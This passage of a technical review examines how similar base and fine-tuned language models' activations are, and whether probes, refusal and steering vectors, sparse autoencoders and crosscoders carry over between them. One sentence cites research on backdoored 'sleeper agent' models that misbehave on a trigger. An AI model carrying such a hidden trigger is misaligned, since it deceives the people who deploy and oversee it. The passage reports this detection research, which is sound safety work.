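Debiased CKA leaves the diagonal out. In the version that Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, describe as the current standard, K and L are XXᵀ and YYᵀ for the uncentred activations, with their diagonals set to zero. Let s(M) be the sum of all the entries of a matrix M. Then

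H(K, L) = [tr(KL) − 2 s(KL)/(n − 2) + s(K) s(L)/((n − 1)(n − 2))] / (n(n − 3))

debiased CKA = H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) · H(L, L))

The extra terms do the job of centring. Unrelated data now score about 0, and the score can be negative.

Murphy and colleagues tested ordinary and debiased CKA by comparing image networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. They also shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures. After shuffling, ordinary CKA was just as high for MEG recordings and only slightly lower for fMRI, while debiased CKA correctly fell to zero. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), a study of language-model representations, uses debiased CKA as its main measure and nearest-neighbour overlap as a check.

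Debiasing doesn't correct for missing coordinates. Chun and colleagues show that the score is too low if researchers record only a sample of the coordinates, and that it can drop to about half its true value when the sample is no larger than the number of dimensions in which the activations effectively vary. Neuroscientists often can't record every coordinate, but anyone with a language model's weights can save the whole vector.

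Procrustes alignment has a similar problem when there are far fewer tokens than coordinates. The vectors in each model can then be nearly perpendicular and similar in length, and a rotation can move one such set almost exactly onto another. A low residual on the tokens used to fit R may therefore mean little. Using separate prompts for the fit and the measurement, as in Zhou, avoids this problem.

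Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the chance level of both CKA and Procrustes scores grows roughly in proportion to d/n. For nearest-neighbour overlap, it is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,000 tokens. They propose a correction that works for any measure:

1. Compute the score for the correctly matched tokens.
2. Shuffle the tokens of one model many times, and recompute the score each time.
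3. Set a threshold near the top of the shuffled scores. Count anything below it as 0, and rescale the rest so that a perfect match is still 1.

The correction can change a study's conclusions. Earlier work suggested that vision and language models become more alike as they grow. After calibration, most of that trend disappeared from CKA and similar measures, while the overlap between neighbours remained. Gröger and colleagues also warn against searching all pairs of layers and reporting the best match, because the highest of many scores will be high even by chance. Cross-checkpoint patching normally avoids this by using the same layer in both models.

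Shuffling is less useful when one model is a fine-tune of the other, because it tests whether the two are related at all, which is already known. It still shows how much of a high score would have appeared even if the models were unrelated.

### Small features that matter

All of these measures give more weight to directions in which activations vary a lot. Kornblith and colleagues show this for CKA by rewriting it in terms of principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered from most to least variation. CKA weights each pair of components, one from each model, by the product of their variances.

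Suppose one feature accounts for 99% of the variance and another for 1%, and fine-tuning replaces the smaller one with something unrelated. CKA is then 99²/(99² + 1²), or about 0.9999. If the features take only the values plus and minus a fixed amount, the centred cosine averages 0.99, which is a larger drop than CKA's but still a high score. A later layer with large weights on the smaller feature would nevertheless receive nothing useful. Nearest-neighbour overlap is more likely to detect the change, because when many tokens have nearly the same value of the large feature, the small one determines which are closest.

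A rotation of one small feature is even harder to detect. If the plural direction from the earlier example accounts for 1% of the variance and turns by 30 degrees towards a previously unused direction, the overall centred similarity, tr(XᵀY) with both matrices scaled to norm 1, falls only to 0.9987. CKA stays at exactly 1 because the turn preserves every dot product between tokens, even though a patch would distort the plural signal.

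This happens in practice too. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work by Ding and colleagues, who removed low-variance components from a network's activations. Linear probes became significantly less accurate, but CKA barely changed. In a language model, only a handful of directions may determine the CKA score. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (Liu, Hsiung and colleagues, 2025) used CKA to compare neighbouring layers of Llama-2 chat models. The rise and fall of CKA across the layers closely followed changes in the top three principal components on most datasets, but did not match changes in the top ten. These comparisons were between layers of the same model, so the number of directions that determine the score could be different for a base model and its fine-tune.

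### Similarity and behaviour

A similarity score is a poor guide to how a network behaves, because it can stay the same when important changes occur and shift with unimportant ones. Davari and colleagues trained an image classifier to produce whatever pattern of CKA scores they chose while keeping its outputs nearly the same. They could make its layers look alike or different, while accuracy fell only from 85.9% to about 85.5%. They optimised the network for these scores, so the experiment doesn't show how often CKA misleads in ordinary training.

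*KLAS* (Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in predicting which layers of two vision transformers of different sizes would work well when stitched together with a small trained layer in between. CKA identified only 5.5% of the good combinations, while a measure that compared the class predictions available from each layer identified 88.9%. A base model and its fine-tune are much more alike than these two networks, so CKA may do better there, but a high score still isn't a substitute for testing whether the later layers can use the activations.

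### What to report with a patching result

Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and explaining what each one captures. Researchers running a patching study should calculate them at the layer they patch, on the same prompts and tokens, because an average over general text may hide a change in the few activations they copy.

The most useful measures to start with are the centred cosine, the relative distance and the size of the shift between the two models' average activations. They compare activations coordinate by coordinate, which is also how a patch transfers them. It helps to report the lowest values across tokens as well as the average, and to repeat the calculation without the coordinates and tokens that have massive activations. If the result changes a lot, a few extreme values were responsible for it. The patch should normally keep these values, since the receiving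 layers may depend on them.

Comparing the Procrustes error before and after alignment, on prompts not used to fit R, tests for a global rotation. If the error is large before alignment and small afterwards, the two models probably hold similar information in rotated coordinates. If it stays large, a rotation is not the main difference. R is reliable only for directions in which the activations vary. In the four-token example, the third coordinate is constant, so the centred data can't determine whether R keeps or reverses its sign.

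Debiased CKA, with a shuffled control, measures whether the pattern of similarities among tokens has survived fine-tuning. A high CKA with a low centred cosine suggests a rotation. If both are low, fine-tuning has changed the features themselves, or a few outliers have distorted both scores. A study should name the version of CKA it used, because *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) finds that different versions give different values on the same data.

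Scores for a fine-tuned model and its base may all be close to 1, where differences are easy to overlook. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) spreads out high CKA values by converting them to angles with the arccosine. A score of 0.99 becomes about 8 degrees, and 0.9999 becomes about 0.8 degrees.

Even a near-perfect overall score can hide a change in the one feature that a patch depends on, so the study should check that feature separately. If the base model reads the feature along a direction w, the researcher can project both models' activations onto w and compare the resulting values, Xw and Yw. Their correlation shows whether the fine-tuned model still carries the same signal along w, and the ratio of their spreads shows whether the signal has become stronger or weaker. In the four-token example, with w pointing along the first coordinate,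 the ratio is 1 but the correlation is 0. A low correlation shows that the base model would receive something different from what it normally reads along w, but it doesn't show why the signal changed.

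## How similar are the activations of released base and fine-tuned models?

The measured similarity between a released base model and its fine-tuned version depends on the layer, the input text and the training method. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers, while reinforcement learning has the model generate its own answers and makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. In the comparisons so far, reinforcement learning has usually changed the activations less than supervised fine-tuning. Most published scores use CKA or nearest-neighbour overlap, neither of which can detect a rotation of the activations.

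### Early, middle and late layers

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared released base models with their supervised fine-tunes, using Mistral-7B and the OLMo 2 series (1 to 32 billion parameters). They averaged each text's token activations into one vector, then computed CKA over samples of 1,000 texts. In the 32-billion-parameter model, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The distance between the base and fine-tuned models' average activations was below 1.0 for most of the network but rose above 12 in the last five layers. Activations in both models also grow much larger over roughly the last fifth of the layers, so part of that rise may reflect their scale.

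These CKA scores are probably higher than a comparison of individual tokens would give. Averaging over a text hides changes that differ from token to token, and 1,000 vectors are few enough to bias ordinary CKA upwards.

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, compared individual tokens, using models they had fine-tuned themselves. They updated all the weights of GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on six datasets covering sentiment classification, question answering and English–French translation. In every case, the largest changes in CKA came in about the last tenth of the layers. They describe these changes as "in the order of 0.7 to 0.9". If that range refers to CKA scores, even the most changed layers stayed fairly similar to the base, but it could instead refer to the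 relative depth of the layers, which would mean that substantial change began about 70% of the way through the network.

However, the middle layers of a network aren't always stable. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compared Llama-8B with LoRA fine-tunes that score the quality of answers, and found that the activations drifted most in the middle and final layers.

Similarity scores in the late layers can be low even if the basis hasn't changed, because these layers prepare the next-token prediction, which fine-tuning is supposed to alter. Given the prompt "Write a poem about autumn," the base model may predict another writing exercise, as in a school worksheet, while the instruction-tuned model predicts the first line of a poem. Their final activations will differ even if every direction has the same meaning in both models. If fine-tuning has barely changed the output matrix, the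 basis at the last layer can't have changed much either.

The two models may also reach their predictions at different depths. *The Convergence Gap* (2026) decodes a next-token prediction from every layer and measures how far it is from the same model's final prediction. In six pairs of released models, the instruction-tuned version settled on its final prediction later than the base did, even after matching the models on the confidence of their final predictions. At the same late layer, the base model's prediction may therefore be nearly final while the tuned model's is still changing, which would make their activations less similar even if they share a basis. Researchers could reduce both problems by comparing only tokens for which the two models make nearly the same prediction, both at that layer and at the end.

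### Are the most changed layers the important ones?

Li and colleagues also examined which layers their fine-tuned models relied on, using edge attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. An edge connects one component's output to a later component's input. The method estimates how much the model's preference for the right answer would change if the signal on an edge came from a corrupted prompt. They kept the 400 highest-scoring edges for each model and task, then checked them by actually patching in the corrupted signals. Performance fell by 79 to 86%, compared with 44 to 67% for 400 random edges.

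The important edges clustered in a few layers, often not the ones whose attention patterns had changed most. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of a change is only weakly related to causal importance. Their layer-by-layer comparison mainly uses attention patterns, so it is less direct evidence about changes in CKA. Edge attribution also identifies the parts the fine-tuned model uses for the task, some of which the base model may already have had, so it doesn't locate what fine-tuning added.

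A training experiment by Zhao and colleagues also suggests that the layers that change most may not be the most useful ones. Applying LoRA to only the middle layers of OLMo2-7B gave 37.5% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with about 28% for LoRA on all layers. Training only the bottom or top fifth of the layers worked less well. Similarity scores alone are therefore a poor way to choose where to patch, since a patch in a middle layer with a CKA of 0.98 may carry more of what matters for a task than a patch in the last layer with a CKA of 0.94.

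### Web text and instructions

In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) tested whether the similarity between Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version depends on the input. They ran both models on the same texts and saved the last token's activation after each of the 42 layers. They then computed the nearest-neighbour overlap from each text's ten closest neighbours by cosine distance.

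On web text, mostly news articles, matching layers of the two models had similar neighbours at all depths. On prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions with requirements that a program can check, the neighbours overlapped much less in the later layers. Wolfram and Schein present these results as heat maps rather than exact scores, but the contrast is clear. They suggest that early layers do processing that both models use, such as basic grammar, while instruction tuning mainly affects what later layers do. They also say the developers may have trained only the later layers.

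The choice of token probably made the contrast larger. The last token of an instruction is where the tuned model has to begin its answer, so the two models' predictions are likely to differ most there. At the end of a news extract, the two models are more likely to predict similar continuations. The result therefore doesn't show whether instruction tuning changed the meaning of any direction.

It does show that a high average similarity on web text can't justify a patching experiment on chat prompts, because the models differ most on that kind of input. Chat prompts also usually contain special tokens that mark the speaker's turn. The base model may have seen these rarely or never, so its activations on them may be unusual.

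Even on the right inputs, a high neighbour overlap is weak evidence of a shared basis. For one web page about climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the ten nearest neighbours. Different companies trained these two models, and their activation vectors have different numbers of coordinates. Wolfram and Schein noticed that many of the neighbouring texts ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, so a superficial feature may have produced the match.

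CKA can be as high between unrelated models as between a base model and its fine-tune. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.962 among base models from four different families on 173 problems that none of them solved. On 100 problems that all of them solved, it was 0.827. The small samples may have inflated both scores. The paper also reports a higher CKA between models with random weights (0.864) than between trained ones (0.612).

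### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, compared the effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on released reasoning models. Their main supervised pair was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek fine-tuned from it on answers from the much larger R1 model. Their main reinforcement-learning pair was that distilled model and Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, which Nvidia trained from it with an unusually long run of reinforcement learning. The inputs were long solutions to difficult maths problems that Qwen3-32B had written.

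Chan and colleagues measured neighbour overlap as the number of neighbours in both models' lists divided by the number in either list. With ten neighbours per token, the average over all layers was 0.068 for the supervised pair and 0.484 for the reinforcement-learning pair. That is roughly one shared neighbour in ten for the first pair and six or seven in ten for the second. With 50 neighbours, the scores were 0.132 and 0.577. CKA also fell sharply after supervised fine-tuning but stayed high after reinforcement learning.

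Two of Chan and colleagues' other tests do detect rotations. One correlates each coordinate in the first model with the same coordinate in the second. These correlations were weak for the supervised pair and considerably stronger for the reinforcement-learning pair. In the other test, they trained a linear probe on the first model's activations to classify news articles by topic, then applied it unchanged to the second model. The probe lost less accuracy after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. But news topics are broad, and a probe for them could still work after changes that would disrupt a finer feature.

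Chan and colleagues also fitted a Procrustes rotation between each pair and scored how nearly it matched coordinates one to one. They treated the squared entries in each row of the rotation matrix as probabilities and calculated

score = 1 − (average entropy of the rows) / log d

where d is the number of coordinates. The score is 1 if each coordinate in one model corresponds to a single coordinate in the other, and 0 if each is spread evenly over all of them. For a stream of 1,536 coordinates, as in these 1.5-billion-parameter models, a random rotation would score about 0.10. The table gives the scores on the maths solutions and on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects.

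| First model | Second model | Training | Maths solutions | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Supervised | 0.108 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | Long reinforcement learning | 0.161 | 0.834 |
| Qwen3-4B | Polaris-4B-Preview | Reinforcement learning | 0.437 | 0.971 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | zero_ppo_think_Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 0.634 | 0.992 |
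| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Polaris-7B-Preview | Reinforcement learning | 0.658 | 0.962 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-PSR | Reinforcement learning | 0.812 | 0.984 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B-SimpleRL-Zoo | Reinforcement learning | 0.948 | 0.996 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen-2.5-0.5B-SimpleRL-Zoo | Reinforcement learning | 0.992 | 0.998 |

The fitted rotation for the Nemotron pair scores 0.161 on maths, close to the score of a random rotation. This doesn't support Chan and colleagues' description of it as nearly a permutation, meaning a reordering of the coordinates. The same pair scores 0.834 on MMLU-Pro, which counts against their argument that long reinforcement learning makes the coordinate basis drift, because a global rotation would be a property of the weights and should appear on any varied set of texts.

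The low maths score may come partly from the measure. It counts all coordinates equally, but activations from a narrow set of texts vary little along many directions, so noise can largely determine the fitted rotation. The difficult maths set contains only 32 verified solutions. A later experiment also makes a global rotation less likely. Chan and colleagues trained both models separately, on the same data, to turn each passage into a single vector for tasks such as search, and the pair's maths score rose to 0.864. Nothing obvious in this training would rotate either model towards the other's basis, so a real rotation would probably have remained.

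The supervised pair scores low on both kinds of text. Its coordinates may have changed, but a large change in the features themselves could produce the same scores. Ward and colleagues found similar backtracking directions in a Llama model and its R1 distillation, which suggests that at least some directions can persist through this kind of training.

These pairs also differ in starting model, data and amount of training, so the training method may not explain the whole contrast. *RL's Razor* makes a better-controlled comparison between experimental fine-tunes that performed similarly on a new task. The neighbour-based CKNNA score between fine-tune and base, measured on random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to that task, was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning had evidently changed how the model represented ordinary text as well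 as the task.

### Training stage and recipe

Many developers now train a model in several stages, so a comparison of the final model with the original base includes the effects of every stage. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) gave base models extra training on about 27 billion tokens, with an emphasis on maths, code and science, and then applied reinforcement learning. The extra training changed more than 90% of the weights, and its effect on CKA differed from model to model. Reinforcement learning changed about 5% of the weights, and CKA between the checkpoints before and after it stayed above 0.998 in three models and on three kinds of text.

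The first stage of post-training can change even a single feature's direction more than the later stages do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fits linear probes to several checkpoints of OLMo models. The probe directions after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and in the reasoning version had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with one another. Their similarity to the base model's direction was 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter model.

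Fine-tuning recipes also vary between releases from the same developer. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compares the weights of eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and finds a cosine similarity above 0.99 between corresponding layers in every pair. But the relative weight change was 10 to 20 times larger in the Llama-3.2 models than in Mistral, with Llama-3.1-8B in between. The paper suggests more aggressive preference training as the cause but doesn't test this. Weight changes don't translate directly into activation changes, but a difference of this size is a good reason to measure each pair separately, even within one model family.

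## Do probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders carry over?

Researchers often build an interpretability tool on a base model and apply it unchanged to fine-tuned versions. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), for example, fits linear probes for truth on an unmodified model and uses them to estimate which statements its fine-tuned checkpoints represent as true. Reusing a tool this way also tests whether the models share directions, which CKA can't do.

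A linear probe gives an activation x the score w·x + b, where w is a direction and b a constant. Suppose fine-tuning only rotated the activations, so that the fine-tuned model computed Rx wherever the base model computes x, where R is a rotation matrix. A probe fitted to the base model would then give the rotated activation the score w·Rx + b, which equals (Rᵀw)·x + b. If the rotation is large, this is the score of a probe pointing in an unrelated direction. A new probe fitted to the fine-tuned model could use the direction Rw and work as well as the original, because (Rw)·(Rx) = w·x. When a reused probe fails, refitting it therefore tests whether the information is still there but along a different direction.

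### Probes for harm and truth

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that share alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"). Each probe read the residual stream at one layer, averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to two models fine-tuned from the same base, DeepSeek's R1 distillation and the developer's instruction-tuned version.

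The study scores probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so chance is 0.5. The study also measures how far fine-tuning rotated the "safety direction", which runs from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on unsafe ones. The last two columns of the table show how much of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts the reused probe kept, and how much would be expected from a simple geometric argument.

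| Base model (AUC of its probe) | Fine-tuned version | Angle | AUC of reused probe | AUC of newly trained probe | Separation kept | Predicted (cos θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.878) | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.875 | 0.881 | 98% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (0.908) | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.897 | 0.930 | 88% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (0.899) | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.903 | 0.923 | 92% | 86% |
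| Qwen2.5-32B (0.931) | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.942 | 0.958 | 95% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.878) | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.872 | 0.899 | 91% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (0.908) | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.925 | 0.948 | 90% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (0.899) | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.926 | 0.951 | 88% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (0.931) | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.938 | 0.948 | 99% | 96% |

The safety direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On OR-Bench, a separate set of toxic requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, the change was −0.015 to +0.053. These comparisons slightly overstate how well the reused probes carry over, because the two classes are easier to tell apart in the fine-tuned models. The reused probe's AUC was 0.006 to 0.033 lower on XSTest, and up to 0.06 lower on OR-Bench, than that of a probe trained on the fine-tuned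 model.

The prediction comes from a simple picture of the activations. Suppose safe and unsafe prompts form two round Gaussian clouds with the same spread σ, and their centres lie a distance D apart along the fine-tuned model's safety direction u. A probe along u finds a class separation of D/σ. The base model's probe reads along w, at an angle θ to u. Along w, the centres are only D cos θ apart, but the spread is still σ because a round cloud is equally wide in every direction. The share of the separation that the reused probe keeps is therefore

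(D cos θ / σ) / (D / σ) = cos θ

which is 87% for a turn of 30 degrees. Tsatsos obtained the measured shares by converting each AUC into a separation d′, in units of the spread. The difference between an unsafe prompt's score and a safe prompt's score has mean d′σ and spread σ√2, so

AUC = Φ(d′/√2), and d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUC)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. AUC falls slowly when the classes are well separated. For the distilled Llama model, the predicted loss at 35 degrees would lower the AUC from 0.930 only to about 0.89.

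Under distillation, the reused probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation, more than the predicted 82 to 86% in all four families. The evidence for this surplus is thin, because it rests on four numbers (p = 0.035) and the instruction-tuned models show no consistent surplus. Tsatsos split the 450 prompts into eight groups and tested on each group after training on the other seven. Any two training sets therefore share six of their seven groups, which makes the error margins of 11 to 19 percentage points too narrow. Even with these narrow margins, the prediction falls outside the margin only for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

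A surplus would not be surprising, though, because real activations vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose fine-tuning turns the safety direction by 30 degrees, towards a direction in which prompts already vary three times as much, for unrelated reasons, as they do along the old one. A new probe can gain little from that noisy direction, so the old probe keeps about 98% of the separation that the best new one achieves. Tsatsos gives a related explanation: part of the turn is perpendicular to the probe's weights and so doesn't affect its score.

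Tsatsos built 38 other directions in the same way from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation rotated these directions about as much as the safety direction. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in every model family.

A probe can keep the same AUC after fine-tuning and still flag too many prompts. AUC depends only on the order of the scores within one model, so it stays the same if fine-tuning raises every score equally, even though more scores then pass a fixed threshold. Something like this seems to have happened in the distilled models. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts in the base models and 38 to 68% in the distilled ones.

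The probes may also have relied partly on wording. On XSTest, they beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC, but on OR-Bench the margin was as small as 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models in a pair receive identical text, so a probe that tracks wording could carry over even if fine-tuning had changed how the model represents harm.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that probes for truth carry over too. Each probe was the difference between a model's average activations on true and false statements. They fitted it on five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. On the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the base model's probe scored between 2.3 percentage points below and 3.8 points above the Instruct model's own probe. On a version with only supervised fine-tuning, it scored between 0.4 points below and 2.2 points above that version's own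 probe.

Sharing a base model appears to matter for this kind of reuse. Tsatsos cites earlier work at Anthropic on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. Directions that detected the trigger carried over between sleeper agents with the same base model, but not between sleeper agents with different base models.

### Steering vectors

A probe can work even if the direction it reads has no effect on the model's later layers. Steering tests for an effect by adding a vector along that direction to the residual stream and measuring how the output changes.

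Du and colleagues used their truth directions to push models from answering "TRUE" to "FALSE", or the reverse. They scored each direction by how much it shifted the answers, as a share of the largest possible shift. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the base model's direction scored 0.66 to 0.90 and the Instruct model's own direction scored 0.62 to 0.88. The two scores differed by at most 0.04 on each dataset. So the Instruct model's later layers respond to the base model's truth direction about as they do to its own.

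The results for refusal were very different. For each model, Du and colleagues subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. They then added each resulting vector to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations while it answered harmless requests. The model refused none of these requests without a vector, all of them with its own vector, and only 8% with the base model's vector. The two vectors also had a very low cosine similarity.

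Despite this result, the experiment's third model suggests that the basis did not change. Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT is a separate fine-tune of the same base model. Its refusal vector made the Instruct model refuse 98% of harmless requests, so the two fine-tunes evidently share this direction, even though neither came from the other. The simplest explanation is that both use coordinates inherited from the base, and that the base model's vector represents something other than refusal. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so the difference between its two averages may mostly reflect the subject of the request. The method also selects the most effective layer and token position for each vector, so the vectors' cosine similarity could be low partly because they come from different layers or positions.

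The base model's vector produced refusals to 59% of harmless requests in the base model and 85% in the Tulu model. Its failure in the Instruct model therefore depends on that model's particular training and is not a general effect of fine-tuning.

Ward and colleagues derived one backtracking vector from a base model and another from its reasoning version. These vectors are an intermediate case, because both induced backtracking only in the reasoning model. Ward and colleagues projected the base-derived vector through the output matrix and found that it doesn't directly raise the score of the word "Wait", so its effect must come from how the reasoning model's later layers process it. If it did raise that score directly, the experiment would test only whether the two models share an output vocabulary.

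Adding random noise, the overall average activation or vectors from other reasoning steps had a much smaller effect, although noise alone produced some extra "Waits". However, the base-derived direction was not a reliable probe for where the reasoning model would backtrack, since it was often present without backtracking and sometimes absent when backtracking occurred. A direction that works for steering therefore may not work as a probe.

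Steering can work with an imprecise direction because the experimenter chooses the strength. The backtracking vector derived from the base model has a cosine of about 0.74 with the reasoning model's own vector, so about 74% of its length lies along that direction. Making it 1.35 times as long corrects the shortfall. The perpendicular part interferes only if later layers respond to it. An ordinary patch copies the activation at its original strength, so it can't make this correction.

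### Sparse autoencoders

A probe or a steering vector tests one direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tests thousands of directions together. It approximates an activation as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where each dᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fᵢ(x) measures how strongly that feature is active. An encoder computes these strengths, and training keeps almost all of them at zero for any one token. The features of a well-trained SAE often correspond to recognisable concepts. If the coordinates had rotated, the encoder would activate the wrong features and the reconstruction would usually be poor.

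In 2024, researchers began to test this by replacing a chat model's activations at one layer with the base SAE's reconstruction and measuring how well the chat model still predicted text. Tsatsos gives the figures for Mistral-7B: the base SAE preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance, and an SAE trained on the chat model preserved 99.01%. On this scale, 100% is the chat model's original loss of 1.70, and 0% is its loss after deleting the layer's activation, 10.37. Both SAEs left the loss at about 1.8. A high percentage can still mean substantially worse predictions, since 95% would correspond to a loss of about 2.13.

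Transfer also worked for Qwen1.5-0.5B, but it failed for the first version of Gemma 2B. The failure is probably because the weights of Gemma's base and chat models differ unusually widely. That difference doesn't show whether the directions changed their meaning or the model began to compute different features. In all three families, the SAEs reconstructed tokens with massive activations very poorly. These were mainly the first token of a text and some line breaks. They made up less than 1% of tokens, but their errors spread to the rest of the text, so the Mistral percentages exclude them. Continuing to train the Mistral SAE on 5 million chat-model activations largely fixed this, whereas training an SAE from scratch used 800 million.

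Narrower fine-tunes show the same contrast. The table compares Mistral-7B with MetaMath (a version fine-tuned on maths) and Gemma 2B with a version fine-tuned on Python code. Each comparison uses the base model's SAE and test text from that SAE's original training data. The last row shows the correlation between a feature's strength in the two models, averaged over a sample of features.

| Measure | Mistral-7B and MetaMath | Gemma 2B and its Python fine-tune |
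|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between activations | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Variance the SAE explains, base model | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Variance the SAE explains, fine-tuned model | 0.58 | −10.27 |
| Increase in loss from using the SAE, base model | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Increase in loss from using the SAE, fine-tuned model | 0.16 | 4.21 |
| Average correlation of a feature's strength | 0.96 | 0.39 |

Negative explained variance means that the reconstruction is worse than using the average activation for every token. The Gemma SAE had evidently failed, though about 10% of its sampled features still had a correlation above 0.8. Code may not be the only reason for the poor result, because the Python model was fine-tuned from Gemma's chat version and so was two rounds of fine-tuning away from the base. The maths result comes from web text and may not hold on maths problems, where fine-tuning probably changed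 more.

High explained variance can also be misleading when a few extreme values account for most of the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs in vision models left 1.3% of all variance unexplained, but about 34% of the variance in the image content.

### Same features, different activity

An SAE can reconstruct both models' activations well even if the two models activate different features. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. Switching from web text to chat transcripts raised the base model's unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model as well added only another 2 to 3%. Most of the loss therefore came from the change of text, so a comparison that changes both the text and the model would overstate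 the effect of fine-tuning.

Galichin and colleagues also examined tokens where the activations differ more. They ran the base and chat models on the same web text and selected tokens whose activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which made up about 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. For each token, they divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in at least one. The result ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Each SAE activates 100 features per token, so the two models shared roughly 18 to 67 of them.

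Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning keeps the base model's features but changes when they activate. They support it by showing that the SAE's reconstruction of the chat activation is closer to that activation than the base model's activation is, with 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared error. This test is fairly easy to pass on the selected tokens. If the base and chat activations have equal length and a cosine of 0.9, the squared distance between them is 20% of their squared length, so an SAE with a squared error of 10% would give a ratio of 0.5 without capturing anything specific to chat. An SAE with many similar features may also switch between them after a slight change in the activation, which would exaggerate the drift.

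Their refusal experiment is more direct. In Gemma-2-2B, they selected the 64 base SAE features that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model, and used them to rebuild that model's refusal direction. The rebuilt direction had a cosine of 0.51 with the true one, and adding it made the chat model refuse harmless requests about half the time. When they instead selected the features that responded most to the same requests in the base model, only five were also in the first set, and the rebuilt direction produced refusals less than 5% of the time.

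This helps explain why a base model's refusal vector can fail in a chat model. The chat model appears to build its refusal direction partly from features the base model already had, but those features don't activate on the same requests in the base model. A difference of averages depends on which features are active as well as on their directions, so its direction can change even if the features' directions don't. But a cosine of 0.51 leaves about three-quarters of the squared length of the refusal direction unexplained. Some of that may be new to the chat model, and some may be missing from the SAE.

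### Crosscoders

An ordinary SAE has only one direction for each feature, so it can't represent a feature that points in different directions in the two models. A crosscoder can. It computes one set of feature strengths from both models' activations on the same token, then reconstructs each model with its own set of directions:

x_base ≈ b_base + Σⱼ fⱼ d_base,j

x_chat ≈ b_chat + Σⱼ fⱼ d_chat,j

If fine-tuning rotated the whole basis by R, the crosscoder could learn the same features with d_chat,j = R d_base,j. The cosine between a feature's base and chat directions would then be low for most features. It would be low for only a few features if fine-tuning moved only those.

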